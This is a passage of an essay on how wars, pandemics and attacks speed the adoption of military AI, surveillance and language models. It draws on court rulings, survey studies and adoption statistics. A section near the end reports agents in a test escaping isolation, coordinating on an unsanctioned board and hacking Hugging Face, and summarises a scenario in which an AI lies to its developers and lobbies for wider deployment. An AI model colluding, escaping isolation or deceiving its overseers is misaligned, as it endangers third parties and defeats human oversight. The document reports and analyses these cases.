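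Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted the company's software to be available for every lawful purpose. A commander can't easily plan around a tool whose maker may object to the mission. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the court's majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. But "lawful" is a weak limit on a new technology, because legislators have had little time to write rules for it.

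On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco blocked an order that barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes the judge as calling the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, however, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Anthropic asked that court to reconsider in October, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

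Neither ruling forces the military to use Claude. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) stresses that even the San Francisco judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The courts are deciding how much a company can lose by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic puts its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars. If the designation stands, other suppliers will have a strong reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers. Vincent reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that 17 former officials warned the appeals court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

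The removal also provides a rare measure of how hard it is to take a language model out of an organisation at war. Eight days after the 2 September deadline, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) cites a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained the model.

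Seven months is slow for software that a firm can start using in an afternoon, but quick for the military. It fits the cost model, in which rented software creates only a weak tie to one supplier. The Pentagon was tied much more strongly to what the software did, since it replaced Claude within Maven but kept Maven running. In 2018, Google decided to leave Project Maven after its employees protested, and the project likewise continued with other companies. A supplier's refusal can change which model an army uses, but it has not yet made the American military give up a use of AI.

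### Why armies at war buy sooner

Most of these tools existed before the fighting that made them famous. Clearview had already sold to police, Israel had used Gospel in 2021, and Maven was almost nine years old when the Iran war began. Being ready gave them the same advantage that a prepared proposal has when a policy window opens. War also changes the buyer's calculation in ways that an Olympic Games or a recession doesn't.

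Delay is far more dangerous in wartime, because an army that waits for better information may lose soldiers or territory. Buyers therefore accept tools that they would have tested for years in peacetime. This is reasonable when the alternative is worse, but it makes a wartime purchase weaker evidence of quality than a peacetime one.

Procurement rules loosen in wartime. Ukrainian drone units earn points for hits they confirm on video and spend them on equipment in an online marketplace. A unit whose drones keep failing can order a different model within weeks, without waiting for a ministry to rewrite a contract. The points encourage units to pursue whatever scores well, which may not be what matters most to the wider war.

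Enemies also keep adapting. Russian jamming made terminal guidance valuable, and new camouflage or a new type of drone can make last year's training images less useful. Suppliers have to keep updating their software, so the version in use in 2026 may be very different from the one bought in 2024. Enemies can use commercial AI tools as well. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's finding that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces.

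Combat produces data that nobody could collect in peacetime. A military exercise can't reproduce thousands of real attempts to hide a tank from a drone. A country at war can trade this data, which is one reason the technology spreads beyond the war.

### Transfers to allies and to civilian security

The best-documented transfer so far is from Ukraine to Britain. On 24 August 2026 the two governments agreed that Britain would be the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defence companies may train models on the combat data, which must stay inside Ukraine's platform. Ukraine can therefore end access later, but the companies will keep the experience they have gained. The Chinese suppliers that improved their software through police contracts benefited in a similar way.

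Under the agreement, the two countries will also jointly develop AI sensors and low-power chips for defence and civilian security, according to Shrivastav in *Ukraine Opens Its 'Avengers' AI Battlefield Database To UK*. This is still a plan, and it would become a civilian transfer only once a body such as an airport or a police force was using the sensors. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) describes a separate plan by the company Enabled Intelligence to train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from the war.

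Maven has also spread to NATO, which bought a version for its headquarters in March 2025. The Washington Institute reports that American forces are said to have used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and that they have announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. NATO's purchase came almost a year before the attack on Iran, so success in that war can't explain it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more likely influence, although NATO would probably have modernised its command systems anyway.

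Clearview moved in the opposite direction, from police to military use. Ukrainian officials already use it for tasks somewhere between war and policing, such as finding collaborators. If Ukrainian police kept using it after the war to find ordinary suspects, that would be a clear case of function creep.

### What peace would reveal

Nobody yet knows whether these practices will outlast the wars. Ukraine is still fighting and the conflict with Iran is unresolved. Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025, but Israel does not publish how often it uses its targeting systems, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether it still relies on them even after a long peace.

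Current use is a poor guide to permanent adoption because war raises the benefit of all these tools. When the fighting stops, armies will need to identify fewer targets and will collect less new video, and the normal rules for buying equipment may return. But an army that expects to face jamming again has good reason to keep paying for terminal guidance, just as a city that expects another emergency has reason to keep its cameras.

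OSRD's record suggests that wartime agencies and emergency purchasing may disappear after the war while engineers, companies and data remain, so adoption should be measured differently then. Useful measures would include how many of the more than 100 companies in the Dataroom are still training military software five years after a ceasefire, and how many of Ukraine's new drones still come with AI once units can no longer earn points for hits. If both figures fell back to the pre-2022 trend, the wartime increase in adoption would have been temporary.

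### Statements on human control

Governments have also begun to discuss limits while the wars continue. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said that advanced AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

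The new agreement goes further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Voice of America noted that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Neither has defined a "major" action, and a terminally guided drone that attacks one vehicle would probably fall outside the term.

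The American government agreed to the principle in the Shenzhen understanding after spending the spring removing a supplier that insisted on a similar contractual limit on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if the government objected only to a company setting the limit. However, a company can enforce its terms by withdrawing its model, while the Shenzhen understanding has no known means of enforcement.

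"Human involvement" also covers very different practices. Suppose officers must approve 1,000 targets in a day. At half an hour per target, the work takes 500 hours, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts, which a large military could easily provide. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve the whole list in under six hours. In either case, the army could say that a human had made every decision. A minimum review time, or a duty to record who approved each strike and on what evidence, would distinguish the two practices, but neither requirement appears in the public accounts from Shenzhen.

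## What the public accepts in a crisis: surveys and survey experiments

Peacock and Wiseman's theory of the tolerable tax applies to surveillance only if support for surveillance rises in a crisis and stays high afterwards. There is fairly good evidence that support rises, but much less on how long the rise lasts, because few surveys began before a crisis and continued for years after it.

### Trading rights for health

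The largest study, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), draws on about 550,000 responses collected in 15 countries during the pandemic. Most came from a weekly survey of about 1,000 people in each of 13 countries, from the end of March 2020 to January 2021. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with statements such as "I am willing to sacrifice my own rights and freedoms during a crisis". Alsan and colleagues counted anyone who answered 6 or more as willing.

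At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77% of respondents were willing to sacrifice rights, ranging from 42% in Japan to about 61% in the United States and 83% in China. Over the whole weekly survey, 75% would sacrifice rights in general, but only 57% would let the government see their personal data.

In a more detailed survey of 13,352 people in seven countries, Alsan and colleagues asked how many of every 100 expected COVID-19 deaths a measure would have to prevent before the respondent would support it. The average answer was 49 for tracking the phones of infected people and 55 for tracking everyone's. Yet 58% of respondents agreed to relax privacy protections when the only stated benefit was "timely and accurate decisions" by the government. These averages can include many people who would accept tracking however few deaths it prevented and many who would always refuse it. Still,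 the contrast suggests that more people agree in principle than would support a specific system.

People in the bottom quarter by income were 14 percentage points less willing to give up rights than those in the top quarter, and people without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. In the United States, Black respondents were 8 points less willing than white ones, although COVID-19 hit Black communities especially hard. Alsan and colleagues suggest that a long struggle for equal rights has made Black Americans more aware of the danger of giving them up.

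The evidence on people who have lived under a dictatorship is mixed. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were substantially less willing to give up civil liberties than other South Koreans. East Germans also became less willing than West Germans as the pandemic went on. But Alsan and colleagues cite another study in which support for measures such as contact tracing dropped less among people who had lived in East Germany.

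### Fear and the threshold for accepting surveillance

Alsan and colleagues describe each person's choice with a simple rule. Someone gives up a right when the health risk they perceive, R, exceeds a personal threshold, c:

R > c.

A crisis permanently changes a person's opinion of phone tracking only if it lowers her threshold, the level of fear at which she accepts tracking. Suppose a woman's threshold is 6 on a scale of 0 to 10. She accepts tracking when her fear is at 8 and rejects it when her fear drops to 4. If living through the pandemic lowers her threshold to 3, she will still accept tracking when her fear drops to 4.

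When local COVID-19 deaths jumped, people worried more, and the added worry made them more willing to give up rights. Alsan and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in worry made people 13 points more willing to relax privacy protections and 23 points more willing to suspend democratic procedures.

They also ran an experiment in which half of the participants outside China saw how quickly infections can grow and overwhelm hospitals. Here the same rise in worry made people 20 points more willing to relax privacy protections and 22 points more likely to want a link to a tracing app. These large figures are extrapolations, because the information raised worry by only 0.13 standard deviations. Its direct effect on interest in the app was therefore about

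0.13 × 22 ≈ 3 percentage points.

Willingness to sacrifice rights fell by up to a fifth of a standard deviation between the end of March and mid-June 2020, as cases dropped and worry subsided. That is roughly 9 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that three-quarters of people answer the same way. The link between worry and willingness stayed about the same until January 2021. This would be expected if people became less worried but the level of worry at which they would sacrifice rights stayed the same. However, Alsan and colleagues did not try to separate these two factors, and their data end well before the pandemic did.

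Information can also make people less accepting of limits on rights. *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, describes an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Those who read about infringements of civil liberties in China and South Korea became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried that the losses would last.

### Interviews before and after an attack

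A terrorist attack during a survey allows a cleaner comparison between people interviewed just before it and people interviewed just after. The two groups should otherwise differ mainly by chance, so the attack probably explains any difference in their answers. *Wait and see?* (Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic, 2021) applied this method to the London bombings of 7 July 2005, which happened during the annual British Social Attitudes Survey.

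Fear of terrorism rose immediately, but support for restrictions took longer to rise. Epifanio and colleagues combined four questions into an index of support for limits on privacy and expression, including email monitoring and compulsory identity cards. They built a second index in the same way for limits on suspects' legal rights, such as detention without charge.

| Interview date | Support for limits on privacy | Support for limits on suspects' rights |
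| --- | --- | --- |
| 8–14 July | No clear change | No clear change |
| 15 July–6 August | Up 18.8% | Up 21.0% |
| 7 August–24 November | Up 19.6% | Up 13.6% |

These figures are changes in an index, so the 19% is not a rise in the share of the public that supports the measures. The shift was about 40% of a standard deviation, enough to move the average respondent from slightly against such measures to slightly in favour. Support for limits on privacy did not fade at all before the survey ended.

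The delay is less certain than the later rise. The first-week comparison used only about 250 interviews, and its estimates were already positive but too imprecise to rule out chance. Epifanio and colleagues, who published the study in 2023, described "little change" that week rather than no change.

People without degrees accounted for the shift on privacy. Labour voters hardly changed their views, even though a Labour government was proposing the new laws. Newspapers mostly described the bombings in the first week and turned to policing and legislation later, as support for restrictions rose. Epifanio and colleagues therefore think the press persuaded people, but their sample had too few newspaper readers to test this directly.

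Whether the bombings lowered people's thresholds depends on whether their fear lasted. Epifanio and colleagues found that the sense of threat tended to fade while support for restrictions held, which would point to lower thresholds. Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard (2023), in *Are the Effects of Terrorism Short-Lived?*, used a larger survey and found that fear stayed high for the full 120 days they examined. If they are right, fear alone could explain the continued support. They also found that most of the extra fear after two smaller attacks, at Glasgow airport in 2007 and on the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, disappeared within about a month.

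American polls followed opinion for longer. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, 47% of Americans told Gallup that the government should take all steps necessary to prevent terrorism, even if that violated their basic civil liberties. The share fell to 40% in June and 33% in September. The London survey ended less than five months after the bombings, about when this American series begins, so the two results are compatible. Support may hold for some months and then decline over the following year.

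Some estimates for other attitudes are much shorter. *The effect of terrorist attacks on attitudes and its duration* (Turkoglu and Chadefaux, 2022) compared successful with failed attacks in 30 European countries. A successful attack lowered life satisfaction by about a quarter of a point on a scale of 0 to 10, and the effect disappeared within two weeks. The paper did not examine support for surveillance, which could easily last longer.

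The type of harm also matters. In experiments described in Jerusalem Multidisciplinary College's *Does mass surveillance really prevent cyberterrorism*, Keren Levy Ganany-Snider and Daphna Canetti found that support for surveillance rose when an attack killed people, but not when it caused only financial or digital damage.

### What people think the system is for

Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, kept the technology the same and changed only the description of its use. In autumn 2022 they surveyed 2,462 people by telephone in Russia and 1,000 people online in each of Estonia, Germany, Turkey and the United States. Respondents first heard or read about a state archive that would store data on all citizens and make dealings with the government easier. The archive could also combine its records with other sources,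 such as street cameras, to find and prosecute people who "violate law and order".

Some respondents got only this general description, while others also got an example of someone the system could ban from public transport. The example made a large difference in Russia.

| Example in the description | Approval in Russia |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.1% |
| Someone who broke a playground bench | 67.3% |
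| Someone who joined an unauthorised protest | 45.9% |
| Both | 59.6% |

When the system was described in general terms, approval was 74.8% in Estonia, 66.7% in Turkey, 65.9% in Germany and 45.9% in the United States, so democracies had both the highest and the lowest approval. Mentioning protesters significantly lowered support in Estonia, Germany and Turkey too. In these four countries, people who were satisfied with public services were more likely to approve, which counts against the idea that frustration with a poor bureaucracy makes people want such a system.

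Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* reports that about 41% of Americans who read that the system could identify protesters approved of it, compared with 45.9% of those who read the general description. The difference was not statistically significant. Approval in the protest version was 33% among people under 30 and 51% among those over 60, and older Americans were more favourable when the description mentioned protesters than when it did not. Only about 250 Americans read the protest version, so the figures for each age group are imprecise.

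Karpa and Rochlitz did not present the system as a response to an emergency, so their results don't show how a crisis changes opinion. But the results suggest that support for a crisis measure depends on whether people still believe in its original purpose. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a study in China based on a survey experiment and 50 interviews, similarly found that support for digital control fell when people learned more about it.

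Research on the Paris Olympics is less developed. In *AI video surveillance at the 2024 Paris Olympics*, Dal Bello, Hirsch-Hoefler and Canetti (2024) argue that exposure to terrorism increases support for surveillance, but that surveillance can itself feel threatening and provoke protest against the state. This is plausible, and it fits the drop in approval when Karpa and Rochlitz mentioned protesters. But the essay gives no survey figures for France, so it can't show whether the Games made people there more tolerant of AI cameras.

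### Stated support and actual use

Small differences in a poll's wording or method can affect its results as much as a crisis does. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, 63% of Americans in a YouGov (2013) poll accepted surveillance cameras as a protection against terrorism. Security Magazine's *Americans Strongly Accept Public Surveillance* (2013) reported that 78% called cameras a good idea in a *New York Times* and CBS News poll from about the same time. That 15-point gap is larger than the fall in willingness to sacrifice rights in spring 2020. To show that opinion has shifted between two dates, pollsters therefore need to ask similar people the same question at both.

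Stated support for a technology can far exceed its use, as it did with Covid tracing apps. In March and April 2020, Samuel Altmann and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States about a possible app, and roughly three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install it. France released its app that June. Fewer than 2 million people, about 3% of the population, downloaded it in the first three weeks, and several hundred thousand of them soon removed it. The comparison is rough, because the survey described a hypothetical app near the peak of the first wave and the real one arrived when infections were low, but the fall in infections is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

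Simon Munzert and colleagues measured use of Germany's Corona-Warn-App directly by combining a survey with records of the apps on participants' phones. Videos that explained and promoted the app had very little effect on how many people installed it, while small payments had a strong effect. Many people who had not installed the app apparently had no firm objection to it and just hadn't bothered.

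Survey answers are still informative. Alsan and colleagues let a separate group of people direct $1,000 of research money to organisations that defend privacy or press freedom, and promote petitions against lockdowns. Their choices matched their stated views fairly well. Survey answers seem to be a better guide to who is more willing than to how many people will act.

Approval also does not amount to consent. *Tracing app technology* (Afroogh, Esmalian and colleagues, 2021), a review of 97 papers on the ethics of tracing apps, treats acceptability and voluntariness as separate requirements. Someone may approve of a health code they had no way to refuse. In autocracies, stated approval may not reflect what people think. Karpa and Rochlitz found 78.1% approval of algorithmic governance in Kazakhstan in March 2025, but *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026),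 which reports an experiment in the same country, found that people who feel watched are less willing to express political views.

### Why a system can outlast its support

Americans' tolerance of most surveillance measures declined in the five years after 2001, yet in 2006 Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions permanent. The public had become less enthusiastic but not hostile. A 2004 poll in FacilitiesNet's *Public Perceptions of Likelihood of Future Terrorist Attack Leads to Support* found that 77% of adults trusted law enforcement to use its expanded powers properly, down from 87% in September 2001. Only 17% felt the government's anti-terrorism programme had taken away much of their own privacy.

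Strong public support helps a government introduce surveillance after an attack, but the government can keep the surveillance as long as most people don't care very much about it. Suppose 70% of voters back a camera network after an attack and 40% still do three years later. If only 2% would change their vote over the cameras, a mayor gains few votes by removing them.

The same indifference that keeps cameras in place works against a voluntary app, because people who don't care neither push to remove the cameras nor install the app. Public opinion is therefore most likely to end a system when it requires effort from the people it monitors.

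Multi-year funding can further weaken the influence of public opinion. Karpa points out that the US immigration enforcement agency, which uses facial recognition and phone location data, has received $75 billion from Congress that it can spend until September 2029. A fall in public support before then would not necessarily affect its budget.

Public opinion may also adjust to the law. Epifanio and colleagues cite research by Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza suggesting that Americans became more supportive of harsh counterterrorism measures after they took effect. If so, high support for an old system may be a result of its survival, and researchers who survey the public years later could easily mistake that support for the cause.

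The evidence better supports the view that systems often stay even after public support has fallen back than the view that they stay because a crisis has permanently changed people's minds. This conclusion rests mainly on American polls taken after one exceptionally large attack, and the London results do not rule out a more lasting shift. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people about the same system before a crisis and for several years afterward. If support stayed above its old level even among people who were no longer afraid, their thresholds for accepting it would probably have fallen.

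## What past crises imply for the adoption of advanced AI

In July 2020, Jack Clark of OpenAI described a possible 2025 in *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (Clark, 2020), written for Foretell, a crowd-forecasting project at Georgetown University. In this scenario, governments pay for AI surveillance to fight the virus, and companies then adapt it to watch crowds and track vehicles. Voters in democracies push back and win restrictions, so authoritarian countries, above all China, collect more data, attract the best companies and export cheap systems.

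The first claim was mostly wrong about the pandemic's role. Governments dropped most tracing tools and health codes, and France adopted crowd-monitoring software for the Olympics. The second claim was right that autocracies would buy Chinese facial recognition, although domestic unrest explains some of that demand.

The evidence gives the least support to the expected divide between political systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They expected large differences between democracies and autocracies but found similar problems in both, such as police reuse of administrative data and staff who did not follow the rules on human oversight. The study covers only six selected systems, so it can't establish how common these problems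 are.

Clark offered a scenario to monitor but gave no probability for it. The suggested measures included the number of computer-vision papers, surveillance companies' fundraising, and press coverage of facial recognition. All of these could have risen just because AI was growing, and none showed whether systems introduced during the pandemic were still in use.

### Rivalry as an emergency without an end date

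In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, competition with China, rather than a virus, accelerates AI adoption. Researchers at a fictional American company discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the news leaks. China is only a few months behind. In one of the two endings, the company carries on, and the US government deploys its AI throughout the military and among policymakers. The AI then cites the race to persuade people to deploy it even more widely. The president's advisers know that the public dislikes AI, but they press ahead, offering job training and unemployment insurance.

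Like the threat of terrorism after 2001, this rivalry is an emergency that nobody can declare over. The scenario illustrates how rivalry could entrench AI, but it isn't evidence of how likely that is. In its other ending, the company shuts the model down.

Later scenarios vary the source of the pressure. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* puts three American companies within a month of each other, adding commercial rivalry to national rivalry. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 and argues that democracies must lead in deploying AI as well as developing it. Anthropic sells AI, so it would gain if governments agreed.

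Tension between countries could also slow adoption. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes a scenario in which geopolitical and economic uncertainty deters investors, large projects lose funding, and firms take years to fit AI into complex work. German firms' investment in frontier technology during the pandemic resembled this scenario more than the one in *AI 2027*.

### How far AI has spread without a crisis

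Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to more than two thirds, depending on the question asked. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, puts the latest figure at 25.0%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a much higher share for large firms.

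*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

Payment records give a figure in between. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That matches an index from the payments company Ramp, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that the index covers only the businesses in Ramp's own transaction data.

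The share of workers counted as AI users depends mostly on how often they must use it to qualify. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's figures for daily and occasional use, and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) gives a figure for weekly use. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 38,375 American adults that covered monthly use, among other things.

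| Group, in 2026 | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| The same, with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | Willison |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI in September | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers who use AI at work daily | 16% | Kemp |
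| US workers who use it at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
| US workers who use it at least monthly | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| US workers who use it at least a few times a year | 53% | Kemp |

If adoption means regular use, between a quarter and a half of American workers have adopted AI. Heavy use is rarer. Lazer and colleagues found that the 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

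The growth in AI use matters more than its level for judging a future crisis. The Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use in November 2025, so older figures are not comparable with newer ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of 2026, based on the new question, which implies growth of about 7 percentage points in a year.

Suppose an emergency added another 5 percentage points to the share of businesses using AI within a few months, about as much as the pandemic added to the online share of American retail sales. That was about five years of growth for online shopping, but it would be less than nine months of growth for business use of AI. Even if every new user stayed, adoption would soon be no higher than the earlier trend would have taken it.

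### What a crisis could still add

Unlike street cameras, a language model costs little to adopt and can be in use within days, and unlike a tracing app, it has many uses. Some of these differences make a language model more likely to stay in use after a crisis, while others mean that a crisis does less to increase adoption.

A crisis contributes less to the adoption of AI because AI costs little to start using. People have few sunk costs to keep them using it, and a forced trial teaches them less when they could already have tried it for a few dollars. A forced trial would matter most for the 55% of American workers who don't use AI regularly, and for organisations where the obstacle is a rule and not the price.

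A technology adopted during a crisis is more likely to stay in use if it has many purposes. When a pandemic ends, a hospital no longer needs an AI system to sort infected patients, but it may still want the same system to write discharge letters. Britain's NHS App similarly outlasted vaccine passes because it had other uses.

AI can also be expensive to stop using even if it was cheap to adopt. Suppose an agency lets an AI agent handle benefit claims during a recession and then dismisses the staff who did this work. If hiring new staff would cost 60 and the interest rate is 5%, the yearly interest on that cost is 3. The agency would therefore save money by keeping the agent as long as its worse performance loses less than 3 a year. It would keep the agent because the staff had gone, as happened with tractors after the Mississippi flood.

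Few firms seem to have gone that far yet. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Another firm's monthly count fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. These counts leave out hiring freezes and vacated jobs that companies don't refill, so they understate how much human capacity has been lost.

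#### Delegation under pressure

A crisis may have more effect on how much people let AI decide than on how many people use it. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look at a case first. People who had enough time after seeing the suggestion were less likely to follow it blindly. During a crisis, an office that already uses AI could therefore go from checking its output to approving it automatically, and adoption statistics would not show the change.

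Governments have more room than private firms to expand their use of AI. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) finds that crisis managers rarely use AI openly to make decisions, because information is unreliable and the choices are morally difficult. An emergency increases the pressure to use AI but also makes the information less reliable. Whether managers then use it depends partly on the rules already in place.

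Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for such rules in administrative law. Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may pursue different goals. Courts have developed rules on what legislatures may delegate and how agencies must justify their decisions. A government could apply similar rules to an AI system before an emergency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, so starting that work only after very advanced systems arrive would be too late. Kingdon's theory of policy windows also supports preparing early.

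In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and classifies five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Dependence on AI is one of the six that are difficult to reverse, because restraint is more disruptive once the economy and the military rely on AI. But a halt to new development could let firms keep using the AI tools they already have. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates such a halt. The classification is Barnett's judgement and is not supported by any statistical test.

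### When AI causes the crisis

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", a term for a smaller disaster that alerts people to a larger danger. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reported that the state considered the attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

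*Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* (2026) sets out eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to restraint. The warning shot has to be likely, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People also have to blame AI, turn against further development and have a workable policy ready. The break-in was sudden, and investigators could clearly attribute it to AI. But it did not cut off anyone's water or electricity, so most people had little reason to feel affected by it.

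Figures on business use allow a rough test of how the break-in affected adoption. Lichtenberg reports that use is now 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months earlier, shortly before the break-in. Those predictions can serve as a pre-crisis trend, and they have been reliable before. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June was in line with that. If the break-in had frightened many businesses away, use should have fallen short of the prediction. Use could have grown even faster without the break-in, but nothing suggests a large loss of users.

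Some writers had expected a weak response. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) argues that disasters alone do not produce regulation, and *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It) suggests that people might respond as poorly as they did to COVID-19. Opinion can still change without affecting use. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had understood the arguments about AI risk for years but felt their force only after the break-in.

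#### Fukushima and Cruise

Nuclear power shows that one disaster can have opposite effects in different countries. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan's reactors closed one after another for routine inspections and did not reopen. By May 2012 none of the country's 54 reactors was running, and by the end of 2024 only 14 had restarted. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half, then built more reactors than any other country.

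Germany had first legislated to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had extended its reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima disaster. Opponents of nuclear power therefore had a tested proposal and a large movement behind it. In Japan, restarting a reactor required new safety approval and, in practice, local consent, so a reactor stayed off unless several authorities agreed. Most business software, by contrast, keeps running until someone decides to stop it.

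The robotaxi company Cruise needed permission to operate. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because, the state said, the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

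Its competitor Waymo kept its permits and was providing more than 200,000 paid rides a week by early 2025, so the technology stayed in use even though the accident ended the company. Similarly, even a heavy penalty for OpenAI in California's lawsuit might do little to reduce the use of AI, because customers can switch to another supplier.

#### Why greater danger may not slow a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why a frightening incident might not restrain the leading developers either. In a simplified version of the model, two companies compete for a prize V that only the first to deploy receives. Deployment causes a disaster with probability p, and the disaster costs each company D, whichever of them caused it. The expected payoffs for one company are

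deploy first: (1 − p)V − pD

let the rival deploy first: −pD.

Deploying first is better than coming second by (1 − p)V, which doesn't depend on D. If V is 100, p is 20% and D is 1,000, a company expects −120 from deploying first and −200 from coming second, so it deploys even though it expects to lose. If a warning shot convinces both companies that D is really 2,000, the payoffs fall to −320 and −400, but the advantage of going first is still 80.

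This result depends on each company believing that its rival will deploy anyway. If both hold back, each gets 0 instead of −120. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable when the expected damage exceeds the advantage of going first. In the example, the expected damage is 200 and the advantage is 80, so neither company would want to break an agreement that it trusted the other to keep. A warning shot could therefore help only companies or countries that can check on each other.

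Tan proposes changing the payoffs by sharing the prize or by imposing a penalty on only the company that causes the disaster. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 400, four times the prize, because a 20% chance of paying 400 cancels the advantage of 80. California's lawsuit applies the same principle of penalizing the company responsible, but damages for one break-in may be far too small to affect a race for a very large prize.

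#### AI as the defence against AI

An AI-related danger can also become a reason to use more AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* expects that a cyberattack on vital services would increase demand for AI defences, and that a pandemic AI helped to cause would speed up the use of AI in medicine. People might not know that AI had played a part in the pandemic.

Project Glasswing fits this prediction. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview, released it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

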